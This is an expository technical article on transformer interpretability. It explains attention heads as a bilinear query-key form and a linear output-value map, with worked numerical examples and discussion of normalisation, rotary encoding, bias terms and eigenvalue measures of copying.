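# Attention heads as linear and bilinear maps: the query-key and output-value decomposition and the role of the softmax

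## What an attention head computes

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models, and each can have dozens to thousands of heads. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

An attention head determines how strongly each position should draw on each earlier one and what to bring over. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internals, often describe each of these jobs with a single matrix. The query-key matrix, W_QK, gives a score to a pair of positions. The output-value matrix, W_OV, turns the vector at one position into what the head adds at the other. Both matrices come directly from the trained weights, so researchers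 can inspect them without running the model. The softmax, which sits between the two and turns scores into shares, cannot be reduced to a matrix.

This description became common mainly through *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that uses it to analyze transformers with at most two layers. The paper presents most of the mathematics as already known, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) also credits Kobayashi and co-authors with the same rearrangement.

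### The model around the head

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied). An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The model keeps one vector at each token position, and each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running vector at a position is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

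Layers come in two kinds. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process information within a position, while attention layers move it between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one number for each possible next token, and a softmax over the vocabulary converts them into probabilities.

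Before a vector enters a layer, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues fold all of these steps except the division into the neighbouring weight matrices.

A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept. To find features, they often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few feature directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) does this for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

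### The usual form

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the standard computation for an attention head. Below, x_i is the residual vector at the destination position (the one that attends), and x_j is the vector at a source position (one it may attend to). A head proceeds as follows.

1. Three learned matrices convert each residual vector into a query, a key and a value: q_i = W_Q x_i, k_j = W_K x_j, v_j = W_V x_j. These are short vectors. Their length, d_head, is 64 both in the original transformer and in GPT-2 small.
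2. The head takes the dot product of the destination's query with each source's key and divides by a constant: s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head. This is the attention score.
3. A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever the source comes later in the text than the destination. Without it the model could look up the very token it is learning to predict.
4. The softmax exponentiates the scores that remain and divides each by their total: A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_il), where l runs over all positions up to i. These are the attention weights. They are positive and sum to one for each destination.
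5. The head adds up the values in proportion to the weights: r_i = Σ A_ij v_j.
6. An output matrix W_O maps this short result back to the full length of the residual stream, and the model adds W_O r_i at the destination.

The division in step 2 keeps the scores at a moderate size. If the entries of a query and a key were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d_head. With 64 entries, a typical score would then be around 8 in absolute value. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size make the softmax's gradients almost vanish, which stalls training.

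Names for these numbers vary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) calls the number that goes into the softmax the "attention logit", and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) calls the number that comes out the "attention score". Here the score is the number before the softmax and the weight is the number after it.

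In an example small enough to work by hand, residual vectors have two coordinates and d_head = 1, so the constant in step 2 is also 1. The query is the first coordinate, the key is twice the second coordinate, and the value is the second coordinate. The output matrix places its result in the first coordinate. Thus W_Q = (1, 0), W_K = (0, 2), W_V = (0, 1), and W_O is a column with entries 1 and 0.

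The text has three tokens, with residual vectors x1 = (1, 0), x2 = (0, 1) and x3 = (1, 1). Take x3 as the destination. Its query is 1 and the three keys are 0, 2 and 2, so the scores are 0, 2 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 7.389 and 7.389, and dividing each by their total, 15.778, gives weights of 0.063, 0.468 and 0.468. The values are 0, 1 and 1. Their weighted sum, calculated with the unrounded weights, is 0.937, so the head's output is (0.937, 0). Adding this to the residual vector at the third position changes it from (1, 1) to (1.937, 1).

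The other two positions run through the same steps with fewer sources:

| Destination | Scores for x1, x2, x3 | Attention weights | What the head writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0, masked, masked | 1, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |
| x2 | 0, 0, masked | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| x3 | 0, 2, 2 | 0.063, 0.468, 0.468 | (0.937, 0) |

The three rows of weights form the head's attention pattern on this text. In the middle row, the query at x2 is zero and matches nothing, but the head still writes 0.5 at that position because the weights must sum to one even when no source scores well.

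### Heads add up

A layer runs many heads in parallel. In the original paper, Vaswani and colleagues stack the short results r of all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as computing each head's output separately and adding them up, because the large matrix can be cut into blocks of columns, one per head, and each block multiplies only its own head's result.

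Suppose two heads of size one produce the results 3 and 5, and the output matrix has the columns (1, 0) and (2, 1). Stacking the results into the vector (3, 5) and multiplying it by the matrix gives (1·3 + 2·5, 0·3 + 1·5) = (13, 5). Multiplying each head's result by its own column gives 3·(1, 0) = (3, 0) and 5·(2, 1) = (10, 5), which also add to (13, 5). In GPT-2 small, the stacked vector has 12 × 64 = 768 entries, and the output matrix splits into twelve blocks of 64 columns, one per head. Programmers prefer the stacked version because one big multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones.

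Because of this additivity, we can describe what a single head contributes. Ferrando and colleagues extend the sum to the logits. The unembedding is also linear, so the logits are a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. Their equation omits the final layer normalisation, whose division depends on the whole sum. The terms are not independent, because a head in layer 5 takes as input a residual stream that already contains the outputs of layers 1 to 4. A change to an early head can therefore alter every later term.

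### Two matrices in place of four

Queries and keys never leave the head. The rest of the computation depends on them only through their dot product, and one can write that product without mentioning either of them:

q_i · k_j = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

The matrix in the last brackets is W_QK. With the constant 1/√d_head absorbed into it, the attention score is simply x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, destination on the left and source on the right. (O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, puts the source first, which transposes the matrix.) Values disappear in the same way. The output matrix multiplies a weighted sum of the vectors W_V x_j, and it may as well multiply each of them before the head adds them up. Setting W_OV = W_O W_V, the whole head becomes

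output at i = Σ A_ij W_OV x_j, where the weights A_ij are the softmax of the scores x_iᵀ W_QK x_j over the sources j up to i.

In the small example, W_QK has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and W_OV has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). For the destination x3, the product x3ᵀ W_QK is (0, 2). Its dot products with the three sources are 0, 2 and 2, the same scores as before. W_OV maps x1 to (0, 0) and both x2 and x3 to (1, 0), so with the same weights the head again writes (0.937, 0). O'Desky averages the residual vectors first, which gives (0.532, 0.937), and then applies W_OV, which gives the same output.

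The regrouping doesn't change what the head computes, but Elhage and colleagues warn that running a model this way would be "horribly inefficient". For one head of GPT-2 small, W_Q and W_K together hold 98,304 numbers, while W_QK multiplied out holds 589,824. The regrouping is useful for interpreting the weights. In a passage that McCormick (2025) quotes, Elhage and colleagues treat queries, keys and values as intermediate results on the way to the two products. The example supports this view and shows that an individual entry of a query has no fixed meaning. If the query had been twice the first coordinate and the key the plain second coordinate, every nonzero query and key would have been different, but W_QK, the scores and the output would have stayed the same.

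The formula still leaves out a real head's bias terms, which one can restore by giving every residual vector an extra coordinate that always equals one. It also doesn't account for position separately. Many newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the matrix between x_i and x_j depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

### Linear, bilinear, and neither

A map f is linear if f(ax + by) = a f(x) + b f(y) for any vectors x and y and any numbers a and b. W_OV is linear, so its output for x3 = x1 + x2 is the sum of its outputs for x1 and x2, which is (0, 0) + (1, 0) = (1, 0).

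A function of two vectors is bilinear if it is linear in each vector while the other stays fixed. The attention score is bilinear. For example, with x3 as destination, the score for the source x1 + x2 is the sum of the scores for x1 and x2, 0 + 2 = 2. The score is not linear in the source and destination jointly, because doubling both multiplies it by four, from 2 to 8.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. The example's W_QK is the column (1, 0) times the row (0, 2), so its rank is 1. In GPT-2 small, W_QK and W_OV each have 768 rows and 768 columns, but their rank is at most 64 because each head's queries, keys and values have only 64 numbers. A source vector can therefore vary along at least 704 independent directions without changing the score.

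These properties make the two matrices attractive to study. If a residual vector is a sum of features, W_OV acts on each feature separately and the results add. A score likewise splits into a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a destination feature with a source feature. In the example, we can read directly from the matrices that a destination with a nonzero first coordinate attends to sources with a nonzero second coordinate, and that the head copies that second coordinate into the destination's first.

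The weights 0.063, 0.468 and 0.468 can't be read from W_QK alone, because they also depend on which other sources are in the text. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) summarizes a head as a bilinear similarity followed by a linear aggregation, which describes both steps accurately but omits the softmax between them. Elhage and colleagues ask whether it is "really principled" to think about W_QK and W_OV independently. They answer with a thought experiment in which one records the attention weights on a first run and holds them fixed on a second. This makes the rest of the head linear, but it takes the weights as given. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a later update from Anthropic, describe understanding why models attend where they do as the core remaining problem. The question remains how much one can predict about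 a head's behavior on a given text from W_QK and W_OV alone.

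## Attention scores as a bilinear form

Because the attention score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j is bilinear, it splits exactly whenever its two vectors do. If x_i is a sum of parts a_p and x_j is a sum of parts b_r, then

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_p Σ_r a_pᵀ W_QK b_r,

with one term for each pairing of a destination part with a source part, and no remainder. In the small example above, W_QK has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and x3 attends to itself with a score of 2. Since x3 = x1 + x2, this score has four terms. The term with x1 on the destination side and x2 on the source side is 2 and the other three are 0, so a single pairing accounts for the whole score.

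The parts can be any vectors that add up to the original vector, such as the outputs of earlier layers. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and O'Desky shows that the score then becomes a sum of token-token, token-position, position-token, and position-position terms. The last term doesn't depend on the text, so a head can use it to attend to the preceding token whatever that token is. Kamath and colleagues split both vectors into sparse-autoencoder features and include the autoencoder's error as an extra part to keep the sum exact. The drawback is the number of terms, since 100 parts on each side give 10,000 pairs.

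### Why W_QK and not its factors

Take any invertible matrix M with d_head rows and columns. Replace W_K by M W_K, and W_Q by (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q. Nearly every query and key changes, but the product does not:

((M⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q)ᵀ (M W_K) = W_Qᵀ M⁻¹ M W_K = W_QK.

The choice of M can change the angle between two keys without changing any score, so this angle, like a single entry of a query, has no fixed meaning.

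The converse also holds, at least for attention without rotary position encoding. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) restates a theorem from earlier work: if two attention layers compute the same function on all inputs, then, apart from degenerate choices of weights, their heads can be paired so that both heads in each pair have the same W_QK. So the layer's behaviour determines W_QK but not W_Q and W_K individually, which have extra degrees of freedom that don't affect the output.

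Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts these numbers. M has d_head² entries. For one head of GPT-2 small, that is 4,096, or 1/24 of the entries in W_Q and W_K. With H heads of the usual size, the fraction is 1/(2H). A single head as wide as the residual stream would waste half its query and key weights, and Morrow suggests that less waste may be one reason models with many heads do well.

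The factors also limit the rank of W_QK to d_head, and O'Desky used the participation ratio to measure how much of that rank trained heads use. The ratio is (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, where the σ are the singular values of W_QK, which give the strengths of its independent directions. It is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero and d_head if d_head of them are nonzero and equal. Across 9,512 heads in fourteen open language models, with head dimensions of 64, 80 or 128, the median ratio was 48.5. Fewer than 1% of heads had a ratio below 2, so very few apply just one matching rule.

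### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

The score of x_i with x_j need not equal the score of x_j with x_i. In the small example, ignoring the causal mask, the score is 2 when x1 is the destination and x2 is the source, and 0 when they are swapped. Many relations in language are also asymmetric. For example, Kamath and colleagues found heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which first names attend to a preceding title, such as "Aunt".

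Like any square matrix, W_QK is the sum of a symmetric part S = (W_QK + W_QKᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part T = (W_QK − W_QKᵀ)/2. For two tokens attending to each other, S adds the same amount to both scores, and T adds opposite amounts. In the example, S has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and T has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Between x1 and x2, S adds 1 in both directions, while T adds 1 in one direction and −1 in the other, which gives the scores of 2 and 0. As Tran and colleagues note, T contributes nothing when a token attends to itself, so that score depends only on S.

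The eigenvalues of S describe how a head treats similar vectors. Along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, a vector scores high with a copy of itself, and along one with a negative eigenvalue it scores low. Migliarini, who studied one GPT-2 head that suppresses attention to similar tokens, counted 33 negative eigenvalues among the 64 largest and suspected that they caused the suppression. O'Desky then found that in every one of the 9,512 heads S has exactly d_head positive and d_head negative eigenvalues, and proved that the construction of a head almost always forces this. The reason is short. For any vector x,

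xᵀ S x = (W_Q x) · (W_K x) = ¼ |W_Q x + W_K x|² − ¼ |W_Q x − W_K x|².

The first term is a sum of d_head squares, and the second subtracts d_head squares. As long as a vector's query and key can vary independently of each other, these squares give d_head positive and d_head negative eigenvalues. We therefore can't infer anything about what a head has learned from the fact that it has many negative eigenvalues.

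O'Desky found that the positive eigenvalues were clearly larger in magnitude in 57% of heads and the negative ones in 14%, with the rest close to even. The mix differs a lot between models. In GPT-2 small the three groups are of similar size, but in OPT-350M the positive eigenvalues are larger in 79% of heads and the negative ones in 0.3%. O'Desky also measured how much of the squared size of W_QK lies in S. For random query and key matrices, the expected share is just over one half. Depending on the model, between 76% and 99% of trained heads exceeded this, and some were almost entirely symmetric. O'Desky warns that such measures don't identify what a head computes.

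All fourteen of those models are decoders, which predict each token from the ones before it. Encoders such as BERT fill in missing tokens using the tokens on both sides. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds across text, image and audio models and finds that W_QK is more symmetric in encoders. In decoders, a few columns of the matrix tend to be unusually large, so a few coordinates of the source vector affect the score much more than the others.

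Their explanation starts from the training updates to W_QK. Each time the model uses token j to predict token i, the update includes a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ. A decoder uses each pair of tokens in one direction only. An encoder can also use i to predict j, which adds a multiple of x_j x_iᵀ, and if the two multiples are similar, their sum is nearly symmetric. The proof assumes that they are similar. In practice, encoders predict only 15% to 30% of tokens at a time, so most pairs do not get both updates. Still, Saponati and colleagues found that symmetry increased as they trained encoders from scratch. They also tried initializing encoders with W_Q equal to W_K. On Wikipedia text, a 12-layer encoder initialized this way reached the ordinary model's final loss in 20% fewer epochs, but the method gave no gain on a smaller dataset of online comments.

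The two studies are compatible, since decoder heads can be more symmetric than chance and still less symmetric than encoders. But they measure slightly different objects. Saponati and colleagues computed one matrix per layer, the sum of its heads' W_QK matrices, and no head computes its scores with that sum. Their finding about columns also depends on the coordinates of the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate these without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation would not change the symmetric share. Nobody has yet explained why decoder heads are more symmetric than chance.

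### Bias terms

Many models add a learned constant vector to every query and another to every key. Multiplied out, the score (again with the constant 1/√d_head absorbed) becomes

(W_Q x_i + b_Q)ᵀ (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + b_Qᵀ W_K x_j + x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ b_K + b_Qᵀ b_K.

The last two terms do not contain x_j, so they add the same amount to the score of every source. The softmax cancels any such amount, so the scores 0, 2 and 2 give the same attention weights as 5, 7 and 7. Only these two terms contain b_K, so the key bias has no effect on the model.

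Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved this and checked it on trained models. When they replaced all the key biases in versions of RoBERTa-large, an encoder, with random numbers between −5 and 5, accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96.4%. Doing the same to the query biases lowered it to 70.1%. They also trained GPT-2 small with and without key biases, and the average test losses were 2.9251 and 2.9250.

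The query bias affects the attention weights through the term b_Qᵀ W_K x_j, which depends only on the source. This term raises the scores of some sources relative to others, by the same amount at every destination. A component of the residual vector that is the same at every destination has the same effect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found heads in which the constant component of the destination vector raises the scores of name tokens, and others in which it raises the scores of correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

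Bilinearity also lets us measure this preference exactly, because the average score a source receives from a set of destinations equals the score it would receive from their average vector. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, studied image models in which some sources draw attention from nearly every destination, and more so in deeper layers. They added a term w · x_j to each score, with a learned vector w for each head, and fine-tuned the models. The new term then approximated each source's average score, most closely in the deeper layers. Computing this term in advance takes little compute, so they could use it to skip unimportant sources and keep most of the accuracy.

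A part that all the sources share acts like a key bias and drops out in the softmax. Reading W_QK directly can therefore be slightly misleading, because the matrix can contain large entries that multiply only this shared part. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) raises this problem for its own measure and argues that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, should keep such entries small.

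### What changes in real architectures

The formula x_iᵀ W_QK x_j describes a head that reads the residual stream directly. Real models add further steps, and the score changes as follows (constants and biases left out):

| Architecture | Attention score |
|---|---|
| No normalisation | x_iᵀ W_QK x_j |
| Normalisation before the head | x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / (n_i n_j) |
| Normalised queries and keys | x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / (\|W_Q x_i\| \|W_K x_j\|) |
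| Rotary position encoding | x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(i − j) W_K x_j |
| Keys shared between heads | x_iᵀ (W_Q^h)ᵀ W_K x_j, with one W_K for several heads h |

**Normalisation before the head.** The normalisation divides the two vectors by n_i and n_j, and W_QK absorbs its other steps. For a given text, n_i and n_j are fixed, so the score is still an exact sum over pairs of parts, all divided by n_i n_j. But when the vectors change, n_i and n_j change too, so the score is not bilinear in the vectors. For example, doubling a source vector leaves its score unchanged.

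Dividing by n_i rescales all of a destination's scores by the same factor, which makes its attention more or less concentrated without reordering the sources, but dividing by n_j can reorder them. Suppose the small example used the common variant that divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is 0.707 for x1 and x2, and 1 for x3. With x3 as destination, the score for x2 rises from 2 to 2.83 while the score for x3 stays at 2, so they no longer tie. These two sources differ only in their first coordinate, which W_QK multiplies by zero on the source side. Directions that have no effect on x_iᵀ W_QK x_j can therefore still affect the score by changing the vector's length.

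Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, regard this interference as a threat to heads that should respond to only one kind of information, such as position. They prove that it vanishes only if each kind of information occupies its own orthogonal subspace and always has the same length there. To measure the effect in practice, they trained models to add numbers. About 90% of the vectors in these models had lengths within 20% of the typical value. When they changed the lengths by up to 10%, attention switched to a different token in about 1% of cases. This effect is small, but the models were trained only for addition.

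**Normalised queries and keys.** Some recent open models, including Qwen3, also normalise each query and key. This cancels the earlier division by n_i and n_j, because normalising a vector gives the same result whatever its length. The new divisors depend only on the query and key, so directions that W_Q and W_K map to zero again have no effect. Menary and colleagues show that different kinds of information then need only be linearly independent for heads to separate them. Their models built this way, which also normalised the values, did about as well as ordinary ones on familiar addition problems but worse on unfamiliar ones.

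The sum over pairs again holds on a given text once we measure the two lengths. But W_QK alone no longer determines the score, because |W_Q x_i| and |W_K x_j| depend on the separate factors. Most choices of M change these lengths, and only rotations and reflections preserve them (fewer still if the normalisation also applies a different learned scale to each coordinate). Multiplying W_Q by ten also makes every entry of W_QK ten times larger without changing any score, so the overall size of W_QK in these models doesn't indicate how sharply a head attends.

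**Rotary position encoding.** Rotary encoding splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product then depends on the two positions only through the distance i − j. The matrix R(i − j) in the table collects the relative rotations. For each fixed distance, the score is exactly bilinear, with its own form of rank at most d_head.

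The pairs turn at very different speeds. In the usual setup, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token. If a query and a key both have the entries (1, 0) in that pair, they contribute 1 to the score at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and −0.42 at distance 2. In the slowest pair of a head with 64 coordinates, the same entries still contribute 0.99 at distance 1,000. Slow pairs can therefore compare content over long stretches of text, while fast pairs are sensitive to exact position.

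Rotary encoding gives the coordinates inside a head a meaning they otherwise lack. M must leave the scores unchanged at every distance, and Tran and colleagues prove that it can therefore only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head with 64 coordinates, this reduces the number of free parameters in M from 4,096 to 64. The key bias is also no longer redundant, because its term becomes x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(i − j) b_K, which varies with the distance to the source and so raises the scores at some distances relative to others. Namazifar and colleagues tested only models without rotary encoding.

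Bento splits the form at each distance into the form at distance zero and a remainder. It defines ρ as the squared size of the remainder relative to the form at distance zero, averaged over distances 1, 2, 4 and so on. If ρ is zero, the head gives the same query and key the same score at all these distances. Bento compared ρ with performance on a test for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with a lower ρ tended to do better on the test, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were in the lowest 7% of heads by ρ in TinyLlama but only in the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B, so a low ρ narrows the search for induction heads but is not enough to identify them.

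A rotary head applies the bilinear form at distance zero only when a token attends to itself, the one case in which the form's antisymmetric part contributes nothing. O'Desky's results for the two rotary models in the survey, Pythia-70M and Mistral Small, use this form, so they apply to scores between different tokens only insofar as the rotation is slow or absent. Pythia rotates only a quarter of each head's coordinates, which makes its results easier to interpret than Mistral's. The survey's two BLOOM models use ALiBi, which avoids this problem because it leaves the bilinear form unchanged and subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to the distance between the tokens.

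**Keys shared between heads.** To save memory, many models let several heads use the same keys and values. Mistral Small has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so each set serves four heads. Each head still has its own W_QK, and its scores are still a bilinear form. But all four matrices contain the same W_K, so a change in a source vector that W_K maps to zero has no direct effect on the scores of any of the four heads. The heads also share one M. Morrow observes that this further reduces the number of redundant parameters, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes the same sharing on the value side. It is therefore meaningful to compare how heads within a group use the same key coordinate, but not heads with separate keys. Editing W_K to change one head's scores also changes those of the other three.

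## The output of an attended token as a linear map

When a head attends from position i to position j, it adds A_ij W_OV x_j to the residual stream at i. The destination affects this term only through the number A_ij, so the vectors that different destinations receive from the same source differ only in length. A head therefore cannot send one part of a source vector to one destination and a different part to another. In the small example, x2 contributes 0.5 · (1, 0) when the destination is x2 and 0.468 · (1, 0) when it is x3.

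W_OV is simpler than W_QK in some respects. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that rotary encoding acts on queries and keys. W_OV therefore stays the same at every distance between tokens. Normalisation before the head divides the source vector by n_j, which changes the length of the contribution but not its direction.

Bias terms are simple too. If a model adds a constant vector b_V to every value, the head writes

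Σ A_ij W_O (W_V x_j + b_V) = Σ A_ij W_OV x_j + W_O b_V,

because the weights sum to one. The last term is the same vector at every position of every text. With b_V = 1 in the small example, each destination would receive an extra (1, 0), whatever it attends to.

Some newer designs do not use a single linear map. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, point out that a non-linear step between W_V and W_O lets a head compute more. In their best version, the model multiplies each entry of the head's weighted sum of values by a number between 0 and 1, which it computes from the destination's vector. The contribution of a source becomes A_ij W_O G_i W_V x_j, where G_i is a diagonal matrix holding those numbers. Two destinations that give a source equal weight can therefore receive different vectors from it, and the value bias no longer adds the same vector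 at every destination. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.026 to 5.761.

*GatedV* (2026) instead applies a non-linear function to each value before the head sums the values. A source token still contributes the same vector to every destination that gives it the same attention weight, but this vector is no longer a linear function of x_j, so we can't split it into one term per feature.

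### From tokens to logits

W_OV maps one residual vector to another, and both are hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply it by the unembedding matrix W_U on the left and the embedding matrix W_E on the right. The product, W_U W_OV W_E, has one row and one column per vocabulary entry. Each token's column lists how much each logit would change if the head attended to that token with a weight of 1. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries per head.

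In a one-layer model without MLPs, the expanded matrix describes everything the head does to the logits, apart from normalisation and any position vectors in the residual stream. The description is less accurate in a deeper model. A first-layer head still reads plain embeddings, but later layers also read its output, and the matrix covers only the direct path from the head to the unembedding. For a head near the end of the model, the direct path accounts for most of its effect on the logits, but earlier layers have added so much to the source vector that it may no longer resemble the token's embedding.

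Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested how much this matters in practice in six models with up to 70 billion parameters. They collected word pairs for 20 relations, such as country and capital. For each head, they used the expanded matrix to calculate the share of pairs in which the second word was among the tokens the head promotes most when it attends to the first. They also ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and calculated the same share from each head's real output. In one version they made each head attend only to the word itself, so most of the remaining disagreement between the two shares should come from what earlier layers had done to the word's vector.

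In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads between the two scores was then 0.85 for capitals, 0.76 for copying and 0.44 for matching a work to its location. With normal attention, the correlation for capitals stayed the same, but the one for matching a word to its last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. So for most relations the weights identify the right heads, even deep in a model. This is a weaker result than predicting a head's output on a particular text, since the correlations compare averages over many words.

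Elhelo and Geva found similar evidence by removing heads. When they removed the heads with the highest scores for capitals from Pythia 12B (up to 150 heads), its accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to 0%. Removing random heads instead left it at 95%. The method found few recognisable heads in early layers, where the direct path should matter least. Elhelo and Geva suggest that these early heads perform operations that output tokens can't express.

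### Copying and eigenvalues

The simplest thing a head can do with a token is copy it, which means that attending to the token raises its logit. Elhage and colleagues found so much copying in one-layer models that they looked for an automatic way to detect it, and they settled on a test based on eigenvalues.

An eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. If M is the expanded matrix, v is a weighted combination of tokens. Attending to this combination raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions if λ is positive, and lowers them if λ is negative. Since v usually has entries of both signs, it often describes two groups of tokens, such as singular and plural words. When λ is positive, attending to either group raises the logits of its own members and lowers those of the other group. Eigenvalues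 can also be complex, in which case M rotates some combinations into others.

Random matrices have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so a head whose eigenvalues are almost all positive is unlikely to arise by chance. The test uses the eigenvalues of the matrix itself, so it avoids the even split forced on the symmetric part of W_QK. The calculation also takes little compute, because the products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. For a head of size 64, one can therefore use the 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O in place of one with 2.5 billion entries.

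A common summary of the eigenvalues is their sum divided by the sum of their magnitudes, a formula given in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025). The ratio is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. Elhage and colleagues (2021) used an eigenvalue summary to conclude that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree. They got the same impression from reading the largest matrix entries by hand.

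A clean copying matrix isn't enough to make a head useful. Adhikari trained tiny models on sequences with two names, one of which appears twice, where the correct output is the other name. In a model with a single head, each name raised its own logit and slightly lowered those of the other names. But the head attended to both names about equally, so the model gave each a probability of about one half. A model with two heads solved the task. One head simply copied. Half of the other head's eigenvalues were positive and half were complex with negative real parts, and its output pointed mainly along the difference between the correct and the incorrect name.

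A head can have only positive eigenvalues and still not copy every token, as Elhage and colleagues warn. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the expanded matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (4, 6) has eigenvalues 2 and 3, so it gets the highest possible score of 1. But its first column is (−1, 4), so attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 4.

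This can happen because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (3, −4), point in almost the same direction. The first token is the vector (1, 0), which equals 4 · (1, −1) − (3, −4), a small difference between two larger vectors. The matrix doubles the first of these and triples the second, which gives (8, −8) − (9, −12) = (−1, 4). If the eigenvectors were at right angles, positive eigenvalues would guarantee that every token raises its own logit.

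The same problem affects eigenvalues elsewhere in the study of transformers. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026), which concerns attention patterns across many layers, notes that for matrices without orthogonal eigenvectors, eigenvalues control only long-run behavior. This limitation matters for W_OV because a head applies it only once.

### Other measures of copying

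Elhage and colleagues also consider measures that use the diagonal of the expanded matrix, where each entry is one token's effect on its own logit. For the two-token example, the candidates give different answers:

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue score | Sum of eigenvalues divided by sum of their magnitudes | 1 |
| Diagonal | Each token's effect on its own logit | −1 and 6 |
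| Trace | Sum of the diagonal | 5 |
| Rank of own token | Share of tokens that raise their own logit more than any other | 1 of 2 |

The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so positive eigenvalues guarantee that tokens raise their own logits on average, here by 2.5. A few tokens with large entries can dominate this average, and the diagonal shows which ones. However, a token with a long embedding vector gets large entries whatever the head does. Dividing each entry by the lengths of the vectors involved corrects for this, but the same correction is not possible for an eigenvector, because it mixes many tokens. For this reason *An induction head in disguise*, a study of the 24 heads in a small character-level model, switches from eigenvectors to the diagonal to find out what the strongest copying head copies.

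The length of a token's embedding doesn't affect the rank of the token's own logit, because it multiplies the whole column by the same factor. But a test that requires this logit to rank first misses a head that turns a word into its capitalised form. Elhelo and Geva relaxed the test for Llama-3.1 by accepting any rank in the top three. They classified a head as copying if at least 15% of the tested tokens passed, so a head they call copying may fail to copy most tokens. Counts of copying heads in different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same measure and threshold. Elhage and colleagues found that the measures broadly agreed on the models they studied, but they do not consider any of them a fully robust definition.

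### What heads copy in larger models

Tests on single tokens also miss heads that copy something more abstract. In models slightly larger than their main examples, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from "concept" heads, which copy the meanings of words, including words that span several tokens.

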